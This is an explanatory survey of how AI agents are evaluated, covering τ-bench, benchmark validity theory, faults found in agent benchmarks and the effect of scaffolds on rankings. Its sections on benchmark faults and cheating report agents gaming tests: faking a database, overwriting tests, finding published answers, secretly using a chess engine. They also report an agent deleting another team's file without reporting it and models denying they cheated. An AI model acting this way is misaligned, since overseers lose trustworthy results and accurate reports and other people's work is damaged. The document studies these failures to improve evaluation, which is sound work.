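# Evaluation protocols for AI agents after static benchmarks

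## What an evaluation protocol for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps toward a goal. Most tests of language models are static benchmarks, which give every system the same fixed set of tasks in the same form and score them by fixed rules. An evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures in an evaluation: what the testers ask, how they run the system, how they score it and how they interpret the result. The list of questions makes up most of the protocol for a model that answers exam questions, but the list of tasks is a smaller part of the protocol for an agent.

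### One customer-service task, from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark built at the company Sierra. It began with two domains, a shop and an airline. In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't have both. In the task's instruction, Davis then prefers whichever option saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes Davis as in debt, sad and very brief.

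A second language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, plays Davis by writing the customer's messages from the instruction. The agent doesn't receive the instruction, so it has to find out what Davis wants through the conversation. It does receive the policy document, and it has 15 tools, which are functions that look up or change records in a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders.

A language model only produces text. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, gives it the policy and the tools, keeps track of the conversation, and turns its output into a database call or a message. The database, the tools and the simulated customer form the environment, meaning everything the agent acts on. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold a "harness" and explains that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the scaffold together. Some published results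 are reported for both together. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives its coding scores for pairs, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex scaffold.

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. This one ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal, and then a grader scores it. A grader can be a program, a model or a person; here it is a short program with two checks. First, the final database must match the one that a single correct action would produce, which is returning the bottle and refunding Davis's credit card. Second, the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64"; the latter is the amount the exchange would have saved. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score is their product. Otherwise, the agent can look up any information and word its messages however it likes.

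The grader is fast and objective, but it sometimes passes rollouts that should fail and fails ones that should pass. Yao and colleagues note that an agent still scores 1 if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without asking Davis to confirm. Anthropic reports that on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, and the grader marked the rollout as a failure. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese counterpart to τ-bench, notes that the original still contains unsolvable tasks after several revisions.

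### Three meanings of "dynamic"

τ-bench fits the definition of a static benchmark only in part. Its tasks and scoring are fixed, but the customer's replies depend on what the agent has just written, so no two agents face quite the same conversation. People call tests like this "dynamic", and they use the same word for two other things.

One of them is a supply of new items, which are single questions or tasks. Testers write or generate them so that no system can have seen them before. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions procedurally generated tasks, which a program can produce without end, as a way to keep a benchmark current.

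"Dynamic" can also mean that the tester chooses each item based on earlier answers, in which case the items need not be new. Graduate admission tests such as the GRE have worked this way for years, using item response theory, a family of models that predict success from a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method applied to AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, where about 31 well-chosen items gave an estimate with 95% reliability.

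Interaction over time, the sense in which τ-bench is dynamic, is independent of both. τ-bench reuses the same 165 shop and airline tasks for everyone, so it offers no protection against an agent whose model has memorized them. A freshly generated set of algebra problems does offer that protection, and tells a tester nothing about conduct in a conversation. Anyone who proposes to replace static benchmarks with "dynamic evaluation" therefore has to say which problem they want to solve. (Truong and colleagues use "dynamic measurement" for something else again: following an ability that itself changes over time.)

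### What static benchmarks do well

Static benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and their results can be compared. A program can grade thousands of answers overnight, and a team that reruns the same tasks after every change will notice when something has stopped working.

Critics tend to undervalue how easily results from static benchmarks can be compared. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom respond to recent announcements that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. Developers announce successes but not failures, so the success rate is unknown. They often leave out the cost and how much a human mathematician helped. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a fully static protocol, with 68 open problems chosen in advance, a budget of $300 per problem, a published scaffold and no human help.

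Even a fixed list of problems needs a protocol. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason and run Python code for up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), but it has to submit an answer at 660,000 tokens. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. These settings can affect scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the group raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out, and two months later it regraded old runs after finding a fault in its grader. The same page lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath differed from Epoch's own: a stronger scaffold, more computation, or a different subset of the problems.

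Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7% on the semi-private items with the standard scaffold. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone how much of the difference comes from the items and how much from the way each group ran the model.

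### Where they fall short for agents

A benchmark saturates when scores come so close to the maximum that they no longer separate better systems from worse ones. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, QbitAI, 2026) reports a best Tier 4 score of about 5% in July 2025, when the tier was new, and 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch had written that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. But 31 problems were unchanged, so the revision can't account for most of the rise. Two of the remaining 43 problems are public, and Epoch scores models on the other 41. If OpenAI did the same, 97.6% means 40 right answers, which leaves one problem on which a better model could improve.

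Harder items help distinguish between systems only up to a point, because systems that all score zero are as hard to tell apart as systems that all get the maximum score. On the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored 0%.

Contamination is a different problem, in which the items or their solutions were in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer without deriving it. Bean and colleagues think it likely even when developers act in good faith, and they point to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, where performance dropped significantly on new questions of the same kind. Evaluators usually guard against contamination by withholding items. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version, while Epoch kept the other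 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of those 20. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could not see and 11% of those it could. Eight solved problems are limited evidence, but memorization should have led the model to solve a larger share of the problems OpenAI could see.

Finally, single-turn scoring, which grades one response to one prompt, leaves out most of what an agent does. An agent changes its surroundings as it works, and its early mistakes persist. If the agent exchanges the pet bed before it learns about the water bottle, it has used the only change the order allows and cannot get it back. A quiz question about which option saves Davis more money would test the agent's arithmetic, but not whether it avoids this mistake.

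An interactive benchmark can be closer to the job than a quiz and still differ from it considerably, because the customer is also a language model. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench as its testbed, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones.

### What a score is a measure of

Psychologists worked on this question long before language models existed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the field much of its vocabulary. A construct is the attribute that a test is supposed to measure, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments. Testers infer it from performance rather than observing it directly.

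Cronbach and Meehl distinguished four ways to validate a test. For predictive validity, the investigator gives the test, later measures an outcome of interest, and computes the correlation between the two. Concurrent validity uses the same method, but both measurements are taken at about the same time. Content validity depends on whether the items are a fair sample of a defined universe of tasks. Construct validity is needed when no single outcome or universe of tasks fully defines the attribute being measured.

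In their worked example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if X is used only to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because the same correlation could arise if X measured academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results support the anxiety explanation over the ambition one. A claim that τ-bench measures "customer-service ability" would need a similar set of results, including near-zero correlations where the claim predicts them.

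Later theory merged the four kinds of validity into one. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick's 1995 restatement of an account from 1989, treats validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. Messick describes two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct, as single-turn scoring of agents does. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, difficult prose in a science test lowers the scores of poor readers, and a famous passage in a reading test raises the scores of people who already know it. Contamination, like the famous passage, is a case of what Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness".

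*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of three American professional associations, reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" because evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Anyone who uses a score in a way the test's developer did not propose has to supply the evidence for that use. So a retailer that uses a τ-bench score to predict how an agent will perform at its own complaints desk needs evidence of predictive validity, which here means that the score predicts the agent's later behavior outside the test. The finding about simulated users is a problem of external validity, the broader question of whether a result carries over to other users, settings and tasks.

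### Two kinds of reliability

Psychologists and engineers use the word "reliability" for different things. In psychology, score reliability is the share of the differences between scores that would recur under other acceptable test conditions, such as a different sample of tasks. In engineering, agent reliability means that the agent works consistently, withstands disturbances, fails in predictable ways and does limited harm when it fails.

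The consistency of individual agents can be high while the stability of their ranking is low, or the other way around. Ten erratic agents might come out in the same order on every run of a benchmark because some perform much better on average than others. If ten steady agents have very similar abilities, a new set of tasks might change their ranking.

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of one part of agent reliability, consistency. They call it pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k rollouts of the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

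$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

In their experiments GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. If every task were equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them (0.61 to the eighth power). GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and rarely successful on others, which the 61% average doesn't show.

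### Abilities and dispositions

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes measures of both abilities (what a system can do) and dispositions (what it tends to do). The Tier 4 score measures an ability. Another test measures a disposition by checking how often the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

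Capabilities and dispositions call for different evidence. One sound proof of a hard theorem is strong evidence that a system can prove hard theorems. A disposition concerns how often a system behaves a certain way across situations, and Cronbach and Meehl's general formula fits it well: in situation X, those who have the attribute act in manner Y with a stated probability. A short clean record is therefore weak evidence of a disposition. Zero violations in 100 independent cases are still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and that holds only for situations like the tested ones. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, could make its behavior in the test differ from its behavior on the job.

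Methods also don't transfer well between measuring abilities and measuring dispositions. Truong and colleagues restrict their framework to abilities and exclude safety evaluation because, they argue, the "correct" response there depends on context and values. Researchers who try to measure dispositions by giving language models personality questionnaires face the further problem that those scales were designed and validated for people.

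### How often benchmarks meet the standard

Bean and colleagues checked how closely published benchmarks follow this theory. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024, and keywords narrowed these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers then recorded how each article defined the phenomenon it meant to measure, how it chose and scored its tasks, and what it claimed.

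Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This may be the most damaging of these figures because it affects whether the published rankings are meaningful. Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 48 private problems of the first Tier 4 and reported a score of 19%, with a standard error of 6 points. A rival scoring 25% would have solved three more problems. Luck could easily produce that gap, but a table without error bars would make the rival look clearly better.

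The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged a moderate 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and everything after 2024. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, two of the tests that OpenAI cites for GPT-6 Astra, are too recent to be included.

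## Errors found in widely used agent benchmarks

Whereas Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by what their papers reported, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the benchmarks themselves in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In some cases they did this by showing that an agent with no relevant ability could pass. They started with 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won academic awards, chose ten open-source ones covering a range of abilities, and scored each against a list of requirements called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

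### Task validity and outcome validity

Most of the checklist serves two conditions. Under task validity, an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the task targets. Under outcome validity, the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Put together:

$$\text{has the ability} \iff \text{completes the task} \iff \text{grader reports success}$$

Task validity is whether completing a task reflects the ability being tested, and outcome validity is whether the grade reflects the quality of the work. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent complete a task without the ability, or when a faulty setup stops an agent that has it, such as a website that blocks the agent for sending too many requests. Outcome validity fails when a grader is so lax that it passes bad work or so strict that it fails good work.

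The "if and only if" condition is an idealization for systems this inconsistent. GPT-4o completed some τ-bench tasks in one rollout and failed them in the next, and it would be odd to conclude that its ability had changed between rollouts.

### How an agent passes by doing nothing

τ-bench's airline domain has 50 tasks. In 38% of them, or 19, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent would look up the booking, read the rule and refuse. The database would then end exactly as it began, so the benchmark treats an unchanged database as success on these tasks.

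Zhu and colleagues considered an agent that returns only empty responses. Because it never changes the database, it passes all 19 of these airline tasks and scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

One further airline task (2%) requires text copied word for word from a record. The grader only checks that the text appears somewhere in the agent's messages, so an agent can pass by sending the customer the entire database. The shop domain is much less exposed. About 6% of its tasks are impossible by design, and 3.6% have this grading fault.

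Some of GPT-4o's passes on the impossible tasks were presumably proper refusals, so its score was not necessarily 38 points too high. The grader can't distinguish a refusal from silence, so readers can't tell from the score alone how many passes were proper refusals.

### How wrong code passes

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a GitHub issue in a real software project. The agent edits the project's code, and the grader runs unit tests, which check the code's results on particular inputs. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

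The weakness comes from the tests' original purpose. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the projects' developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. Suppose an issue reports that a function crashes on empty lists and on lists with missing entries, but the developers tested only the empty list. A patch that fixes only the empty-list case will pass. The opposite error is also possible, because a test that expects a certain function name will fail a correct patch that uses a different name.

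Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and colleagues, who found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect patches. Such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A small error rate can have this effect when the leading agents' scores are close.

Automatically generated test inputs help only if they can expose a mistake. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A program that always returns zero would pass every test that used only negative inputs.

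### Scores for the ten benchmarks

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, lists the percentage of applicable checklist items that each benchmark satisfied.

| Benchmark | What agents work on | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
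|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MLE-bench | Machine learning engineering | 100 | 90 | 92.3 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 100 | 60 | 53.8 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 50 | 80 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 50 | 100 | 30.8 |
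| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 | 46.2 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 50 | 40 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | 0 | 80 | 53.8 |

The percentages reflect the number of faults, not their severity. τ-bench gets full marks for task validity even though the paper uses the do-nothing agent as its main example of a task validity failure. The team recorded that fault under outcome validity because the checklist items it violates concern the grader. SWE-Lancer gets 80% for task validity, although an agent can score 100% on it without solving anything. Its tests are in a password-protected archive. The agent can't read them without the password, but it can overwrite them with tests that always pass.

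The reported misestimates also measure different things. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are scores a worthless agent could get, but they don't show that any published result was inflated by that amount. The KernelBench figure comes from kernels (small programs for graphics chips) that agents had written in an earlier project. Zhu and colleagues re-examined them and found that the share counted as correct was about 31 percentage points too high. The benchmark's grader varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shape or layout in memory. For WebArena, where the language model used as a grader accepted empty answers on some tasks, the overestimate was between 1.4% and 5.2%.

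OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated agents' performance because it relied on live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate implies that the agent would have completed all 13 broken tasks.

### The repair of CVE-Bench

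Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker adds a conditional pause to a database query and infers data from the response time. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but a command can appear there without running, so agents could pass by writing it anywhere in the query. This fault had inflated performance by 32.5 points.

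Agents passed one type of attack every time, which revealed another fault. They were supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact the server directly over the same internal network. Success rates fell by 10% once the team blocked that route. The team found the fault by running trial attempts and asking why the results looked too good, and reading the benchmark's documentation would probably not have exposed it.

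### Where the benchmarks stand now

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, explaining the decision in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI audited 138 problems and found material faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found evidence that leading models had memorized the original fixes.

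The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and it withdrew the recommendation.

*J-tau* reports that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks. OSWorld has a second version, which *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists among the references for a podcast on benchmark cheating. It is less clear whether anyone has fixed the problems in WebArena, KernelBench and SWE-Lancer.

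### Agents that exploit the test

Unlike the do-nothing agent, capable agents can find a benchmark's weaknesses on their own. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from a talk by Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and a co-author of the checklist. A coding agent achieved about a sixfold speedup on a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored any data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the code calculated each one on request.

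Stoica and colleagues describe two gaps behind such failures. The requirement gap covers everything people expect of a system but leave out of its written specification. In this case, nobody had written that the database must store whatever users give it. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real use, where values don't follow a convenient pattern. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this trick, but not a database that loses all its data when it restarts, if nobody had thought to require that data survive a restart.

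An agent can also try many solutions against the same test. A grader that was accurate enough for weaker agents may therefore become inaccurate for stronger ones, even if its code is unchanged.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the benchmark reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

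Faisal counts three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. This definition covers more than fooling a grader, and is arguably more useful to an employer. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

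Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is therefore too small to support a ranking. The highest rate, 62.8%, is harder to dismiss because it requires some cheating in at least 16 scenarios.

### Detecting and defining cheating

Gray Swan's overview of its results doesn't explain how the company decides that a run involved cheating. The company also keeps the test items private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check its judgments by repeating the test.

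CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Human reviewers confirmed each reported case of successful cheating, which guards against false alarms. However, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cautions that the tool could still miss cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them, so no human or AI has to judge. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, though an agent may find others. Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

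All of these methods need a line between cheating and resourcefulness, and the wording of the task can move that line. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeats an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess after reading that the test concerns "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed its use of the program in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, the model didn't use the program in any of five further games and lost them all.

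Hoang concludes that the original wording was open to interpretation. That seems right, but the definition is also a clearer instruction, so the change in behavior doesn't prove that the behavior in the first 20 games came from an innocent misunderstanding. The failure to disclose the program's use is some evidence against a misunderstanding.

### The case for repair

Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, accepts that flaws like these are common and recommends building task-based benchmarks more carefully. Tasks should have real business value, come from experts in the field, and be hard enough to separate current models. Results should show where an agent fails as well as its average score. Steunebrink also recommends securing the test environment and checking graders with control submissions, which are work of known quality that testers grade before testing any agent.

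ExpertCrowd-SWE, a coding benchmark that Steunebrink helped to build, uses such controls. Its software builds a task only if the expert's solution scores 1 and two worthless submissions, the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment, score 0. Many of its 100 tasks have further controls. The grader must pass a different but valid solution on 35 tasks, fail a deliberate cheat on 30, and give a lazy attempt a low score on 42.

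These simple checks closely match the faults found in the audit. Testing whether a task passes when the database is left untouched would have exposed the 19 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench, and trying to overwrite the tests would have exposed the flaw in SWE-Lancer's archive. Running alternative valid solutions can reveal tests that are too strict.

The same idea applies beyond code. *FinProBench (2026)*, a benchmark of financial work, requires its scoring guides to separate an expert's document from deliberately degraded versions. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) at Meta check new benchmarks by running models whose relative strength they know. Their checks rejected a deliberately trivial benchmark and five broken graders. Such a check may also count against a sound benchmark on which a supposedly weaker model really is better. Shahidi and colleagues call their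 checks necessary but not sufficient.

Repairing a benchmark also helps preserve comparisons over time. Testers who have kept their rollouts can often regrade them, as Epoch AI did after finding a fault in its FrontierMath grader. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) recommends that every leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaned-up subset, so that readers can see how much the faults affected the scores.

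But a better grader doesn't help when a model has trained on the answers, so the tasks in SWE-bench Verified needed replacing once their solutions had entered training data. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses unpublished changes and withholds 76 of its tasks. This approach is expensive, since 39 experts helped to write tasks and the final 100 came from only 17 of them. Steunebrink's employer, Toptal, supplies such experts, so it has a commercial interest in the advice to hire them. The evidence from the audits still favors keeping the format, repairing the graders and replacing tasks once they leak.

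### What a checklist cannot catch

Cybench received full marks for both kinds of validity. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) later audited 1,518 rollouts on 23 cybersecurity tasks and compared the results with earlier audits of Cybench, which had found little cheating. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, agents cheated in more than a third of their passes, for instance by finding published solutions online. Explicit prohibitions reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. A checklist can require testers to keep answers away from the agent, but it can't list every route by which a future agent might reach them.

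A checklist also can't include a requirement that nobody thought of, as with Stoica's database. Control submissions have the same limit, because someone has to imagine each cheat before testing whether the grader catches it. Satisfying every item on the checklist doesn't show that a benchmark predicts how well an agent will do a particular job.

Even a sound benchmark can yield results that nobody can interpret if testers don't disclose how they ran it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much of this they disclosed. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four on static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact values are tentative.

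## Whether agent rankings hold when the scaffold changes

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit of benchmark papers because of a discrepancy in SWE-bench Verified scores. Two reports gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart. One team had used the benchmark's official scaffold, though readers could no longer easily tell which version, and the other had used a custom one. Both approaches were reasonable, but someone comparing that model with a rival couldn't tell which score to use, or whether the choice of scaffold would determine which model ranked higher.

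### How a scaffold affects the score

A scaffold makes some decisions that readers may credit to the model. Suppose a database lookup times out. One scaffold passes the error on, so the model must decide whether to retry, while another retries automatically. A model that doesn't retry will fail with the first scaffold and may pass with the second. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) assigns decisions, such as retrying, removing duplicates and submitting the result, to either the scaffold or the model. It also reports that the reward on τ-bench, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by 0.267 between the scaffolds supplied with the benchmark. Scaffolds can differ in many ways at once, so this gap doesn't show which decision mattered.

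Changing the scaffold can change the ranking of models if it helps some models more than others, an effect statisticians call an interaction between model and scaffold. If a better scaffold adds the same amount to every model's score, even 20 points, the order stays the same.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Testing for such interactions requires running the same models with several scaffolds, and until recently few people had done so. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found that only two had existing results for four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold.

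The shared harness is the software that runs the tests, as distinct from the scaffold around the model. An agent only has to provide one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The harness starts a separate environment for each task, runs the agent there, records every call to the model and its cost, and scores the answer by the benchmark's own rules. It can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, so an evaluation that took weeks now takes hours.

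Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, they compared two scaffolds: BrowserUse, which automates a browser, and SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Anthropic's Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A tester who used only one scaffold would have unintentionally favored one company's models.

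The choice also affected cost. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to evaluate on this benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. On two other benchmarks, scaffolds built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

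Most of these results come from a single run of each combination, because repeating them would have cost too much. Small differences between two combinations could therefore be luck.

### What the logs revealed

The team also searched the agents' logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search for behavior the researchers describe. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches, they found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the benchmark's answer online. Other agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Accuracy scores can hide how much such errors matter, since an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's card number both get zero.

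Some failures had little to do with the model. Across three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Without the obstacle, the agent might still have failed by making a mistake later in the task.

The team found a more serious fault, through the logs, in one of τ-bench's official scaffolds. This scaffold shows the model a few worked examples before each task, and the file of examples included tasks from the test itself. The team had to discard runs that had cost about $1,000. Accuracy scores alone would have shown some unusually good results without revealing the cause.

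Human reviewers checked samples of the flagged logs and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. This is good evidence that the reported behavior occurred, but it doesn't show how much the tool missed, so the counts are better read as minimums.

### Generalizability theory

Measuring how much a ranking depends on the scaffold requires separating the model's contribution from everything else. Essay exams pose the same problem, because a student's mark depends on the student, the question and the examiner. A strict examiner lowers everyone's mark without changing the ranking, but an examiner who dislikes long sentences lowers only some students' marks and can change the ranking. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed generalizability theory for such cases in a 1972 book.

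The theory first divides the variation in scores among its sources. For agents, these are mainly the model, the task, the scaffold and their interactions. Each source has a variance, which measures how much it spreads the scores. The model variance is large if some models are much better than others whatever the task or scaffold, and the model-by-scaffold variance is large if different scaffolds suit different models.

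Next, the tester chooses the object of measurement, meaning what the scores are supposed to compare. A retailer buying a finished customer-service agent wants to compare complete systems, so an advantage that comes from a good match between model and scaffold is part of what it pays for. A company choosing one model for many products wants to compare models, so the same advantage is noise. The same data can therefore be reliable for the retailer's comparison but not for the company's.

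Before running a different design, the tester can use the estimated variances to predict how reliable it would be, which is called a decision study. This can show, for instance, whether a fixed budget would be better spent on more tasks or more scaffolds.

For ranking models on one benchmark, the formula is

$$E\rho^2_M=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{IMA,e}}{n_i n_a}}$$

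Here σ²_M is the model variance, σ²_IM the model-by-task variance, σ²_MA the model-by-scaffold variance, and σ²_IMA,e the residual variance. The design has n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that more of the observed differences between models would recur with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. The formula omits the average difference between scaffolds because it changes every model's score equally.

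Suppose the four variances are 1.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 3.29. The first three are invented. The last is π²/3, the fixed residual that comes with a standard statistical model for pass-or-fail results. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is

$$\frac{1.0}{1.0+\dfrac{1.5}{50}+\dfrac{0.8}{2}+\dfrac{3.29}{100}}=\frac{1.0}{1.463}\approx 0.68$$

Almost all the noise comes from the scaffold term, which contributes 0.4 of the 0.463. More tasks can't reduce it.

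| Tasks | Scaffolds | Rollouts per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.85 |

A tester who can afford 300 rollouts per model gains 0.02 by tripling the tasks and 0.17 by tripling the scaffolds.
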